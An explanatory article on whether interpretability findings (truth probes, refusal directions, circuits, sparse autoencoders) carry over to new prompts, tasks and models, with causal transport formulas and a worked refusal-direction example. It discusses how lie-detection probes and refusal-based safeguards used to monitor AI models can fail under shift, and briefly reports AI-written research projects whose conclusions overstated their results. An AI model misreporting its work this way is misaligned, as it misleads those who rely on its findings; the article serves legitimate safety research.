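# External Validity of Interpretability Findings Across Tasks, Domains and Model Families

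## Interpretability methods and the problem of generalising from them

Interpretability research tries to explain what an AI model does by studying the numbers the model computes while producing its output. Most studies examine one model, or a handful, using prompts written for the study. People who want to use the results, for instance to monitor a deployed system, usually want to apply them to a different model and different prompts. A finding's external validity is how far it holds beyond the conditions in which researchers obtained it.

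In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran true and false statements of the form "The city of X is in Y" through Meta's LLaMA-2 language models. In the larger models, the internal states for true and false statements separated cleanly, and a simple classifier could tell them apart. Suppose that a company runs a customer-service assistant on another developer's model, and an engineer proposes to use this classifier to catch the assistant lying. The assistant composes its own replies in a conversation, whereas LLaMA-2 was processing supplied sentences about geography. A false reply may also be a mistake rather than a lie. Marks and Tegmark limited "truth" to the factual accuracy of simple statements, excluded deception, and warned that their results might not apply outside the LLaMA-2 family. The engineer's idea may still work, but the original experiment gives only weak grounds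 for expecting it to.

### What the methods measure

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. For every token position the model holds a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. Researchers call the vectors, as they build up from layer to layer, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of the field, write the update roughly as

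new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The attention part consists of several "heads", which bring in information from other token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. A component's activations are the numbers it produces for a given input. Because the components' contributions are added together, a researcher can isolate what one component added, or change the total at some layer and then run the rest of the computation.

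A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as truth, from activations. Marks and Tegmark took the activation at the full stop that ends each statement. In their simplest probe they averaged the activations of the true statements, averaged those of the false ones, and subtracted:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

The result is a vector, θ, whose direction researchers take to represent a concept. The further a new activation lies along θ, the more confidently the probe labels the statement true.

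The usual metric for a probe is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is guessing, and a value near 0 means the probe ranks nearly everything backwards. AUROC depends only on the order of the probe's outputs, so a good value does not guarantee that a fixed alarm threshold will work.

An accurate probe shows that information about truth is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then check by intervening on the model.

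One such intervention is steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. Marks and Tegmark added truth directions to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model's output shifted, on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 means that the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. On LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from the averaging method scored 0.77. The direction from logistic regression, a standard way to fit a classifier, scored 0.13, although both methods used the same training statements and their probes were about equally accurate. A probe's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that its direction will steer the model well.

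Activation patching tests causal effects more locally. Marks and Tegmark gave the model two worked examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They also ran a version with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true, and stored its activations. Then they reran the Chicago prompt many times, each time swapping in one stored vector from the Toronto run, and recorded how much the model's output shifted from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The swaps that mattered fell into three groups of positions: over the city's name, over the end of the statement, and at the last token before the answer. The middle group seemed to encode whether the whole statement was true, and Marks and Tegmark trained their probes on activations from that group.

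Circuit discovery applies similar interventions to the model's parts. Researchers choose a task and a dataset, treat attention heads and MLPs as nodes in a graph, and keep the nodes and connections whose disruption changes the output. What remains is a circuit, a subset of the model that is supposed to carry out the task. To check it, they replace the activations everywhere else with reference values and see how much of the behaviour survives:

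faithfulness = score with only the circuit working ÷ score of the full model

Barez and colleagues call this ratio sufficiency and pair it with necessity, the share of the score that disappears when researchers disable the circuit and leave the rest of the model intact. Both numbers are averages over the dataset that defined the task, so a faithfulness of 0.9 has been shown only for that dataset.

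Unlike probes and circuits, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not require researchers to name a concept or task in advance. An SAE is a small network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a learned set, which can number in the millions, and then reconstructs the activation from them. Researchers label a feature by inspecting the texts on which it is active. The reconstruction loses information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of a 16-million-feature SAE, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features therefore do not capture everything the model does, and findings stated in terms of them have the same limitation.

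### Internal, construct and external validity

Social scientists have long had names for the ways an experiment can mislead. The psychologist Donald Campbell separated internal from external validity in 1957, and he and Thomas Cook made construct validity a separate category in 1979 (Findley, Kikuta and Denly, *External Validity*, 2021).

Internal validity concerns whether the intervention caused the observed effect in the case studied. If disabling a circuit ruins performance, but disabling a random set of components of the same size ruins it just as badly, the experiment has not shown that the circuit matters.

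Construct validity concerns whether the thing measured corresponds to the concept in the claim. A truth probe may instead measure something that correlates with truth, such as how probable the text is. In the city statements, that correlation is 0.85 for LLaMA-2-70B, so a probe that tracked only probability would look much like a truth probe. In the negated statements ("The city of X is not in Y"), the correlation is −0.63, so training on both sets helps to separate the two concepts. A probe trained this way can still track other concepts. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built arithmetic questions in which the right answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeys it. On these questions, a probe trained on city and translation statements, negations included, scored an AUROC of 0.07 on Llama 3.3 70B, which suggests that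 it was tracking compliance far more than truth.

Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) give the classic definition of external validity. *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide from the governance research network EGAP, quotes it as "whether a causal relationship holds over variation in persons, settings, treatments and outcomes". Methodologists now usually say "units" instead of "persons". In interpretability, the units are prompts when the claim concerns one model, and models when the claim concerns language models in general. Settings include the domain and the format of the conversation. The treatment is the patch, ablation or steering vector, and the outcome is the score the researcher records.

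The definition fits patching, steering and circuit analysis, which are used to support causal claims. A probe's accuracy shows only an association, so it is better served by the broader definition from Findley and colleagues, the extent to which inferences from a study's sample apply to a broader population or to other target populations. They also stress that validity is a property of inferences, not designs, so no dataset or technique is externally valid in itself. For example, the city experiment supports the inference that LLaMA-2-13B separates true from false city statements, but gives very little support to the inference that language models register their own lies.

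When a truth probe fails in a new setting, the cause may be poor construct validity or poor external validity. The probe may never have tracked truth, a flaw the original data hid, or it may have tracked truth in the original setting but the model represents truth differently in the new one. Better training data is the remedy for the first problem, and fitting a new probe in the new setting may fix the second. Researchers cannot tell from a poor score alone which problem they have. The evidence on truth probes is consistent with both explanations, since *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports directions that differ by task and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports some that work across many datasets.

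### Other inputs, other tasks, other models

The source is the setting where researchers made a finding, and the target is the setting where someone wants to apply it. A target can differ from its source in its inputs, its task or domain, or its model, and each difference needs its own test.

The mildest change is to new inputs for the same task, such as cities that were absent from the training data. Even this is easy to test badly. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses about 450 statements per model for its lie-detection probes, with 6 to 12 recorded replies to each, and keeps all replies to a given statement on the same side of the split between training and test data. If the replies had been shuffled freely, nearly every test statement would also have appeared in training, and the score would have been weak evidence of how well the probes work on new statements.

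The same study also tests a larger shift, a change of task or domain. It trains its probes on replies in which the model is told to be truthful or to deceive through its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), then scores the probes on up to three other kinds of lying. The available data covered all three kinds for Llama, two for Mistral and Qwen, and one for Gemma. A claim that these probes detect "lying in general" would therefore rest on different evidence for each model.

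Researchers also test whether findings hold in another model. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), a typical example, takes a result from GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B and repeats the experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. But "another model" can mean many things. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, so two training runs that differ only in their random seed produce different instances.

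Some descriptions stop applying even after that small change. Trott points out that the order of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect "layer 3, head 1" to do the same job in two otherwise identical models. Directions have a similar problem because the residual stream has no preferred set of axes. The numbers that make up θ in LLaMA-2 therefore have no fixed meaning in a different model, so the engineer cannot simply use the old probe on the new assistant.

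The lie-detector proposal changes the inputs, domain and model at the same time. Successful tests of each change separately would be encouraging, but they would not establish that the detector works when all three change together, because the effect of a new domain may depend on the model.

### Findings and methods

The engineer can repeat the procedure by collecting honest and dishonest replies from the assistant, labelling them, and training a new probe. Being able to reuse the method does not show that the original finding, that true and false statements separate along a single direction, holds for the assistant. Sharkey and colleagues also distinguish between transferring interpretability methods and transferring conclusions across types of model.

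Published tests often transfer only the method to new models. Von Klinski and colleagues refitted the probe on Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B rather than applying the LLaMA-2 direction to them. A good score from a refitted probe shows that the method works on that model too. It does not show whether the models share a mechanism, or whether the method would work on another model where nobody has fitted a probe.

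A method can also run without error and still produce a misleading result. Many current models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each activation to a few of many small MLPs. Barez and colleagues note that patching one layer of such a model can change which experts are selected in later layers, so the measured effect combines the effects of the patched information and the rerouting. SAE results can also mislead because the features an SAE learns depend on its training text. According to Sharkey and colleagues, SAEs trained on general pretraining text usually lack good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text have them. A researcher who used the former and found no refusal feature could easily mistake a limitation of the SAE for a fact about the model.

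### Which models researchers have studied

Sharkey and colleagues report that the vast majority of mechanistic interpretability research up to early 2025 dealt with three model families: convolutional image models, BERT-type text models and GPT-type text models. They call it a somewhat open question how far the results generalise. "Family" here means a broad type of architecture. In a narrower sense, a family is a set of models from one developer with a shared architecture and training recipe, such as Llama or Qwen, and the GPT type includes many such families.

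Research within a single subfield can be even more concentrated on a few models. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review of research on syntax in language models, found that 30% of all results concerned Google's BERT, released in 2018, and 58% concerned BERT or one of its variants. Two-thirds of the studies used only monolingual models, nearly all of them English.

Newer work has moved on from BERT, but mostly to small open models. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, uses Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, which fit on one graphics card. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) mainly tests GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with roughly 0.1 billion parameters, and its "larger models" have at most 7 billion. Von Klinski and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion parameters and cite computing costs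 as the reason they went no higher. However, *"Did you lie?"* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compares lie detectors across models of widely differing capability, and developers sometimes study their own systems, as in the GPT-4 example above. Still, most published tests use open models far smaller or older than the most capable deployed systems. Outsiders generally cannot see the activations of a closed model.

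Small open models take little compute to run, anyone can repeat the work, and some come with several random seeds and public training data. But they are not a representative sample. Trott observes that nobody has settled what a representative sample of language models would be, and compares this to cognitive science, which long drew conclusions from English speakers in Western, industrialised countries. The narrow range would matter less if all models converged on the same internal solutions. Barez and colleagues find reasonable support for convergence on similar algorithms, but weaker support for convergence on the same representations, which probes and steering vectors depend on.

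Researchers also cannot safely assume that results from small models mislead in a predictable direction. Marks and Tegmark used one dataset of statements that some number is larger than another, and a second of statements that it is smaller. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separated along opposite directions in the two datasets, so a probe fitted to one would tend to label true statements in the other as false, and false ones as true. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they separated along a common direction. A researcher who studied only the smaller model would have reported a failure to generalise that did not occur in the larger one.

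## Stating what was found and what it is meant to cover

"This model has a refusal direction" could mean that a probe predicts when the model will refuse a request, that adding a vector to the activations makes refusals more frequent, or that the model relies on that vector whenever it refuses. One of these claims may hold in a new setting where another fails, so it helps to write down the estimand, the evidence, the source and the target before asking whether a finding transfers.

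The estimand is the exact quantity a study is trying to measure. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that argues for stating interpretability claims in causal terms, define it as the quantity that would answer the question if researchers could compute it exactly. For a probe, it might be the accuracy with which layer-12 activations predict refusal on a certain kind of prompt. For steering, it might be the change in the refusal rate when researchers add a vector v, with strength α, to the activations h:

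effect = P(refusal | do(h := h + αv)) − P(refusal)

The "do" means that researchers set the activations instead of observing them. The evidence is the experiment they ran and the number they got, which estimates the estimand with some error.

### Three levels of causal claim

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence at one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher one. Joshi and colleagues use refusal to illustrate the levels.

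To test for an association, researchers label prompts by whether the model refused or complied, then check whether the activations at some layer predict the label. If they do, refusal is decodable from that layer. This does not show that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. An earlier layer might detect violent vocabulary, which then affects both the later activations and whether the model refuses.

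In an intervention experiment, researchers overwrite the activations and compare the refusal rate with the baseline. A difference shows that overwriting them changes how often the model refuses under the tested conditions, but other mechanisms may also produce refusal, and the effect may not hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

A counterfactual claim concerns a single event that has already happened. Suppose a jailbreak worked and the model gave harmful instructions. A counterfactual claim would identify a change to the activations that would have made the model refuse that prompt. Even if it is correct, the claim covers only that one run and doesn't extend to other prompts.

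Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching does not reach the third level, because a counterfactual requires a causal model that specifies what stays fixed when an activation changes. This seems too strict for some questions. With random sampling switched off, a network is deterministic, so researchers can rerun the prompt with the edited activation and observe the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) treats the network and its inputs as a complete causal model, in which such counterfactuals are well defined. The stricter view is more convincing for questions about concepts, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. To test that, researchers must first know which activations correspond to recognising harm. On either view, the answer for one prompt does not establish what would happen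 on another.

### How often the wording goes beyond the method

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how papers word their claims. They took 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and gave each claim two levels, one for its method and one for its wording. For methods, probing counted as association, while patching, ablation and steering counted as intervention. For wording, "correlates with" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" as the third level.

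Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5% had wording that allowed a stronger reading than the method supports (95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 63%). Most of these were one level too high, typically a patching result described as "the circuit". Another 12.4% of all claims were two levels too high, such as a probing result reported as "the model encodes X". The rate was about the same in abstracts as in the rest of the papers, so even a reader who goes past the abstract has to check which experiment supports each claim.

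The figure of one half is not very reliable. The study counted "may encode" the same as "encodes", and it counted "the circuit" as a claim of uniqueness even where the phrase may have been only a name for what the researchers had found. Reclassifying the 12 claims that depended entirely on such conventions lowered the rate to 47%. The scale is also debatable, because the study's codebook places "encodes" at the third level, while a checklist in the same paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational claim. By the checklist, a probing paper that uses the word would have no gap.

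Claude Opus 4.5 extracted and scored the claims under human supervision, and 84% of the 43 claims checked against the original papers needed no correction. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then classified all 186 claims using the same codebook. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% for DeepSeek V3 to 66% for Mistral Large. Agreement on the level of the wording was 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which was below the threshold of 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance. Even that agreement may partly reflect similar training data. The study is decent evidence that loose wording is common, but weak evidence of its exact frequency. Joshi and colleagues also warn against reading the study as a sign that the underlying findings are wrong.

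### Gaps that matter for transfer

Joshi and colleagues cite a case in which probes could decode information that the model barely used. Probes on BERT identified parts of speech with over 97% accuracy, but removing the information the probes used had little effect on the model's word predictions.

This gap can vary between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) examines how four models represent the broader category that a thing belongs to. Probe accuracy ranged from about 0.5 to 0.9 across models and domains. A second score measured how much editing the same directions changed the models' word predictions. Llama 3.1 8B did fairly well on both, but Qwen3 14B often had reasonable accuracy with little causal effect. Someone who switched from Llama to Qwen and retested only the probe could easily conclude that steering would work on Qwen too.

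A probe's weights also do not show which information the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks a true/false probe into SAE features and disables different sets of them. Disabling features chosen with the help of activation statistics changed the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as disabling the features that best matched the probe's direction.

Patching can show that changing a component is enough to change the output, but not that the component is necessary, because other components may be able to do the same job. Méloux and colleagues describe a "hydra effect", in which researchers disable a seemingly important component but the behaviour survives because other parts of the network compensate. Joshi and colleagues compare the general problem to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but respond differently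 to a magnet. Two proposed circuits can likewise pass every test so far and still behave differently on new inputs.

This affects transfer because the model may refuse source prompts mostly by one route and target prompts by another. A safeguard built on the first route would then do little on the target prompts. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing for both sufficiency and necessity. Passing both tests strengthens the case but does not rule out a second route that is active only on other prompts.

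A real effect can be specific to one dataset. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) studies Mamba-2, a language model architecture that differs from the usual transformer. The study registered its main predictions before running the main experiments, then repeated 102 experimental conditions on a second collection of text. Of these, 32 concerned a pattern around line breaks, which the paper later reclassified as specific to the first dataset.

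### Four ways a target can differ from the source

Political scientists have developed the classic definition of external validity into a framework with four dimensions: populations (the "units" of the older definition), treatments, outcomes and contexts. Generalizing a result across each dimension requires a separate assumption.

A study of refusal can differ from its target in population, treatment, outcome and context. Its prompts might be a hundred blunt requests for dangerous instructions, while real users bury such requests in long conversations. Adding a vector at one layer is a different treatment from adding it at every layer, doubling its strength or removing it. The study might count replies that begin with "I'm sorry" as its outcome, but the operator cares whether the reply contains harmful instructions, and a reply that begins with an apology can still contain them. The context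 covers deployment conditions such as the system prompt, access to tools and conversation length.

Whether a difference is one of population or context depends on the data. Suppose the target contains many German prompts. If the source had both English and German prompts, researchers could estimate the effect for each language and reweight the results to match the target's mix. If every source prompt was in English, reweighting cannot recover the effect in German. Researchers would have to collect German data or argue that language makes no difference beyond the variables they measured. Formulas for transporting effects require assumptions of this kind. Likewise, a new model is a difference in context if the original study used only one model.

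Reweighting prompts does not help when the source experiment has the wrong treatment or outcome. It is better to design that experiment around the intervention and metric that the target needs. A target claim about only the direction of an effect needs weaker assumptions than a claim about its size.

### A claim statement for a refusal direction

*The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference* (Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel, 2025) expresses a general causal claim as "α causes β in γ", which can be wrong in exactly four places: the cause, the effect, the conditions, or the causal link itself. In its fictional example, researchers in one California county find that jury reminder postcards threatening fines raise turnout by 10%. The same postcard has no effect in a richer neighbouring county, and the researchers blame affluence. But the postcard may have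 worked in the first county because its text was longer than the standard reminder's. If so, the researchers were wrong to credit the threat of fines, and a theory about affluence would build on that mistake.

A claim that adding v causes refusal can fail in the same ways. Any large vector might disrupt the model enough to stop it from answering. The increase in refusals might be due to chance. The outputs counted as refusals might be incoherent text that a keyword filter misclassified. Or the effect might exist only for short English requests.

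The statement below uses an invented case with made-up numbers. A team has found a refusal direction in Model A. A company wants its assistant, which runs on Model B, to refuse more reliably when a filter flags a conversation. Several rows of the statement follow Joshi and colleagues' checklist.

| | Source: what the team did | Target: what the company wants |
|---|---|---|
| Estimand | Average change in refusal rate when adding v | Average change in the rate of safe replies in flagged conversations |
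| Evidence | Refusals rose from 40 to 88 out of 100 new prompts; with random vectors of equal length, to 43 on average | None yet |
| Causal level | Intervention | Intervention |
| Inputs | Single English requests, all harmful | Long conversations in several languages, including jailbreaks and false alarms |
| Model | Model A, 8 billion parameters | Model B, from another developer |
| Intervention | Add v at layer 14, at every token | Add a vector refitted on Model B, only after the filter flags a conversation |
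| Metric | Human raters judge whether the reply refuses | No harmful instructions, and normal answers to harmless requests |
| Conditions | No system prompt, no tools | Company system prompt, web search |
| Robustness checks | Three prompt templates, five random seeds | None yet |
| Alternatives still open | v may track harmfulness or general caution; other routes to refusal may exist | The same, and Model B may have no single direction of this kind |
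| Supported wording | "Adding v raised Model A's refusal rate by 48 percentage points on single harmful requests in English." | "The method is worth testing on Model B." |

The metric row is easy to overlook. The team tested only harmful requests, so it cannot know whether v also makes the model refuse harmless ones. It could test this on Model A with little work before anyone starts on Model B. Researchers who prefer to judge interpretability purely by practical results would also need nearly every row, because those results also come from particular prompts, models and metrics.

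### Checking that the result holds at the source

If the original result was a false positive, there is nothing to transfer, and a failure in the target would not be evidence of a difference between the two settings. Méloux and colleagues take their title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using standard analyses, the neuroscientists found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because they had deliberately left out a correction for running many tests at once.

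Interpretability has similar artefacts. Méloux and colleagues trained probes on a version of BERT with random weights instead of trained ones, and the probes still predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. This is possible because a random network preserves some information about which words are in the text, and words like "awful" predict sentiment.

Guessing is therefore too weak a baseline. Méloux and colleagues propose running the same method on many copies of the network with random weights, and computing

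p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained model) ÷ (1 + number of random copies)

Méloux and colleagues compared a trained BERT with 20 random copies. In the sentiment task, every layer of the trained model clearly beat guessing, but none differed significantly from the random copies. In a test on parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from the copies. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a trained model has to beat every copy to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. The sentiment result therefore doesn't show that training mattered, but it doesn't prove that training made no difference either. Méloux and colleagues call passing such a test a very low bar, and want studies to report uncertainty around their explanations as well.

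SAEs need the same kind of check. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) trained SAEs with some components held at or near random values. These scored almost as well as normal SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on probing with a few features (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The baselines were only partly random, since the other components trained as usual, but a good score on these metrics is still poor evidence that an SAE has found the features the model uses. For a steering vector, the corresponding baseline is a random vector of the same length, as in the evidence row of the table.

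Researchers should also rerun the original code. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that does this and applied it to 30 pieces of interpretability research, ten by humans and 20 by AI agents. Over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure, such as a conclusion that did not match the results. The problems are less severe than these rates suggest, because a project failed an item if any of three runs flagged it, and the items included duplicated code, on which human experts mostly disagreed with the agent.

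One AI-written report claimed strong support for a proposed circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance. In another AI-written project, disabling the proposed circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as disabling random components. In human-written work, the problems Bai and colleagues describe were mostly missing materials. One repository lacked the code for two sets of experiments reported in the paper, and another contained a notebook that would not open. Such gaps prevent anyone from checking a finding before building on it, though they do not make it false.

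Reruns are getting easier. The agent needed about an hour for a human-written repository, against more than three hours for a human expert, and *Mechanist* (2026) had three AI systems each attempt to reproduce 16 recent interpretability papers. But a rerun still requires the original paper to report enough detail. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) revisits a finding that a language model writing rhymed verse has features for the planned rhyme word at the line break, before it writes the line. The original report gave no steering strengths or baseline probabilities, so the replicators had to work them out. On small open models they reproduced the shape of the original effect, but none of their probes found the planned-word features. A developer could therefore not use those features to monitor such a model's plans, even though the headline graph had replicated.

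## Working out whether a result can be carried over

The claim statement for the refusal direction lists how the source and target differ, but not which differences matter. Some are harmless, others distort the result in a way that simple arithmetic can correct, and a few make the source experiment useless for the target. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory for telling these cases apart. In *External Validity: From Do-Calculus to Transportability Across Populations* (2014), they call a causal effect transportable if researchers can compute it for the target from experiments in the source and passive observation of the target, given stated assumptions about how the two settings differ.

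Earlier work on external validity mostly listed threats to it. Pearl and Bareinboim think this is because a threat is safer to cite than an assumption, so researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Their method requires researchers to state their assumptions explicitly.

### Causal graphs and selection diagrams

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Every variable has a mechanism, a function that sets its value from its direct causes and background factors outside the graph. Leaving out an arrow from Z to Y is a substantive claim that changing Z will not change Y as long as everything that directly causes Y stays fixed.

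In such a graph, the do-operator do(X = x) replaces the mechanism for X with the fixed value x and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. Suppose that older people seek a treatment X more often, and that age also affects the outcome Y. Then P(y | x), the distribution of outcomes among people who chose the treatment, reflects both the effect of the treatment and the effect of being older. P(y | do(x)) is the distribution of outcomes if everyone received x, which a randomised trial estimates.

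To compare two settings, Pearl and Bareinboim write P for probabilities in the source and P* for those in the target, and draw one graph for both. They then add a square node, S, with an arrow to each variable whose mechanism might differ, either in its function or in the distribution of its background factors. The resulting graph is called a selection diagram. Leaving out an S node requires a stronger assumption than including one, because it means treating the mechanism as the same in both settings, while including one only allows for a difference. If every variable has an S node, the source experiment cannot help.

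### Age, a proxy for age, and a variable the treatment changes

The running example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to use in New York. In the simplest version, New Yorkers are older. Age (Z) affects both who seeks the treatment and how people respond to it, and the only S node points to Z. By the ordinary rules of probability, the effect in New York is an average over age groups:

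P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P*(y | do(x), z) P*(z | do(x))

The graph allows two simplifications. The treatment does not change anyone's age, so P*(z | do(x)) is just P*(z). And no S node points to Y, so once researchers fix the treatment and compare people of the same age, the city makes no further difference: P*(y | do(x), z) = P(y | do(x), z). Substituting both gives the transport formula:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

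The age-specific effects come from the Los Angeles trial and the age distribution comes from a New York census, so nobody has to run a second trial. Demographers have reweighted figures like this for over a century. The diagram adds the conditions under which the reweighting is valid.

Now suppose that neither study recorded age. Instead they recorded language proficiency, which is related to age but affects neither the treatment nor the outcome, and the scores differ between the cities. If both cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers simply acquire the skill earlier, S points to proficiency and the trial result applies unchanged:

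P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x))

Reweighting by proficiency would introduce an error here, because the response depends on age, and a New Yorker with a given score is probably not the same age as someone in Los Angeles with that score. If the scores differ because New Yorkers are older, however, the unadjusted result is wrong, and correcting it requires ages that nobody recorded. The recorded data can look identical in both situations, so no statistical test on them will show which formula to use, and researchers have to know why the scores differ.

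Token counts could mislead an interpretability team in the same way. If the target's logs come from a tokeniser that splits text more finely, the prompts will look longer even though users are writing the same things as before, and reweighting by token count would be a mistake.

In the remaining version, Z is something the treatment changes, such as cholesterol on the path from a drug to heart disease. S points to Z because the same drug changes cholesterol by a different amount in the target population. The average must now use the cholesterol levels that people have when they take the drug, P*(z | do(x)). If no hidden factor affects both drug use and cholesterol, researchers can get these levels by observing people in the target who already take it:

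P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x)

If there is such a factor, they need an experiment in the target, but it only has to measure cholesterol, which takes less time than waiting for heart disease.

Each of these derivations rewrites the target effect until every term either has no S, so it can be estimated from the source experiment, or has no "do", so it can be estimated by observing the target. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure that finds a formula whenever one exists and otherwise returns the part of the graph that rules it out.

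### A graph with no formula

The smallest graph without a formula has four arrows:

X → Y, S → Y, U → X, U → Y

U is a hidden common cause of X and Y, and the mechanism for Y may differ between the settings. Bareinboim and Pearl prove that no formula exists by constructing two worlds. In both, U is a fair coin flip and X copies U. The worlds differ only in how Y works, where "xor" gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1:

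World 1: Y = (X xor U) xor S

World 2: Y = (X xor U) or S

In the source, S is 0 and both equations reduce to Y = X xor U, so observations and experiments there give the same results in both worlds. In the target, S is 1. When the target is only observed, X copies U, so X xor U is always 0 and Y is always 1 in both worlds. But if an intervention sets X to 1, Y is 1 half the time in World 1 and always in World 2. The same available data therefore go with different right answers, so no calculation on those data can be correct in both worlds, however large the samples.

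Without the hidden cause U, P*(y | do(x)) would equal P*(y | x), so we could compute the target effect from observations of the target alone and would not need the source experiment.

### The detection rate of a probe

A probe's detection rate, the share of harmful prompts it flags, involves no intervention, so it needs only the observational version of the age formula. Take a hypothetical probe that catches 95% of harmful short prompts and 60% of harmful long ones. Prompt length plays the part of age:

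P*(flagged | harmful) = Σ_length P(flagged | harmful, length) P*(length | harmful)

Suppose a probe detects 95% of short harmful prompts and 60% of longer ones. If 90% of the harmful prompts in the test set are short, its overall detection rate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. If only 40% of the harmful prompts in deployment are short, the rate there is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 60% = 74%. The rate drops only because the mix of prompts has changed, since the probe performs the same on each kind.

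The weights are shares of the harmful prompts, not of all traffic, so the operator has to label a sample from deployment to estimate them. Without that sample, the operator can still calculate which mixes of short and long prompts would keep detection high enough. If a fraction q of harmful prompts are long, the detection rate is (95 − 35q)%, which stays above 80% as long as q is below about 0.43. The false-alarm rate is calculated the same way, using shares of the harmless prompts. Averaging the AUROCs for short and long prompts does not give the overall AUROC, because the overall AUROC also compares short harmful prompts with long harmless ones.

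Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, work out the general case for medical predictions. They call a variable like prompt length a "prediction error modifier", because the size of the errors varies with it. Their result requires that the outcome relate to the measured variables in the same way in both populations, and that every combination of those variables in the target also be possible in the source. The prediction model does not have to be correct. Likewise, the calculation for the probe works even if the probe tracks something other than harm, provided it catches the same share of harmful prompts of each length in both settings.

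That condition can easily fail. The long prompts in the test set might be pasted documents with a harmful question at the end, while those in deployment might be jailbreaks. Dividing the prompts further by language or type of attack makes the condition more believable but leaves fewer test prompts in each group, and possibly none in some.

### Overlap and bounds

Suppose the team never tested long prompts. The short ones still contribute 0.4 × 95% = 38 percentage points to the detection rate in deployment. The long ones could contribute anything from 0 to 60 points, so the tests show only that the rate lies between 38% and 98%. Testing more short prompts would not narrow this range.

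The missing condition is overlap, which requires that every kind of input in the target also had a chance of appearing in the source. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares AdvBench and HarmBench, two public sets of harmful test requests, with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of text similarity, prompts within the benchmarks scored 0.18 and 0.19 against each other, but about 0.06 against the user queries. For a detection rate, this gap is weak evidence of poor overlap, because most user queries are harmless and should differ from harmful requests. A detection rate depends on overlap with the harmful requests that real users send, which the comparison does not measure.

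Assumptions can narrow the bounds. If the team assumes the probe does no better on long prompts than on short ones, the upper bound falls from 98% to 95%. If it also assumes the probe catches at least 40% of the long ones, the lower bound rises from 38% to 62%. A reader who rejects either assumption can see how much it changed the bounds.

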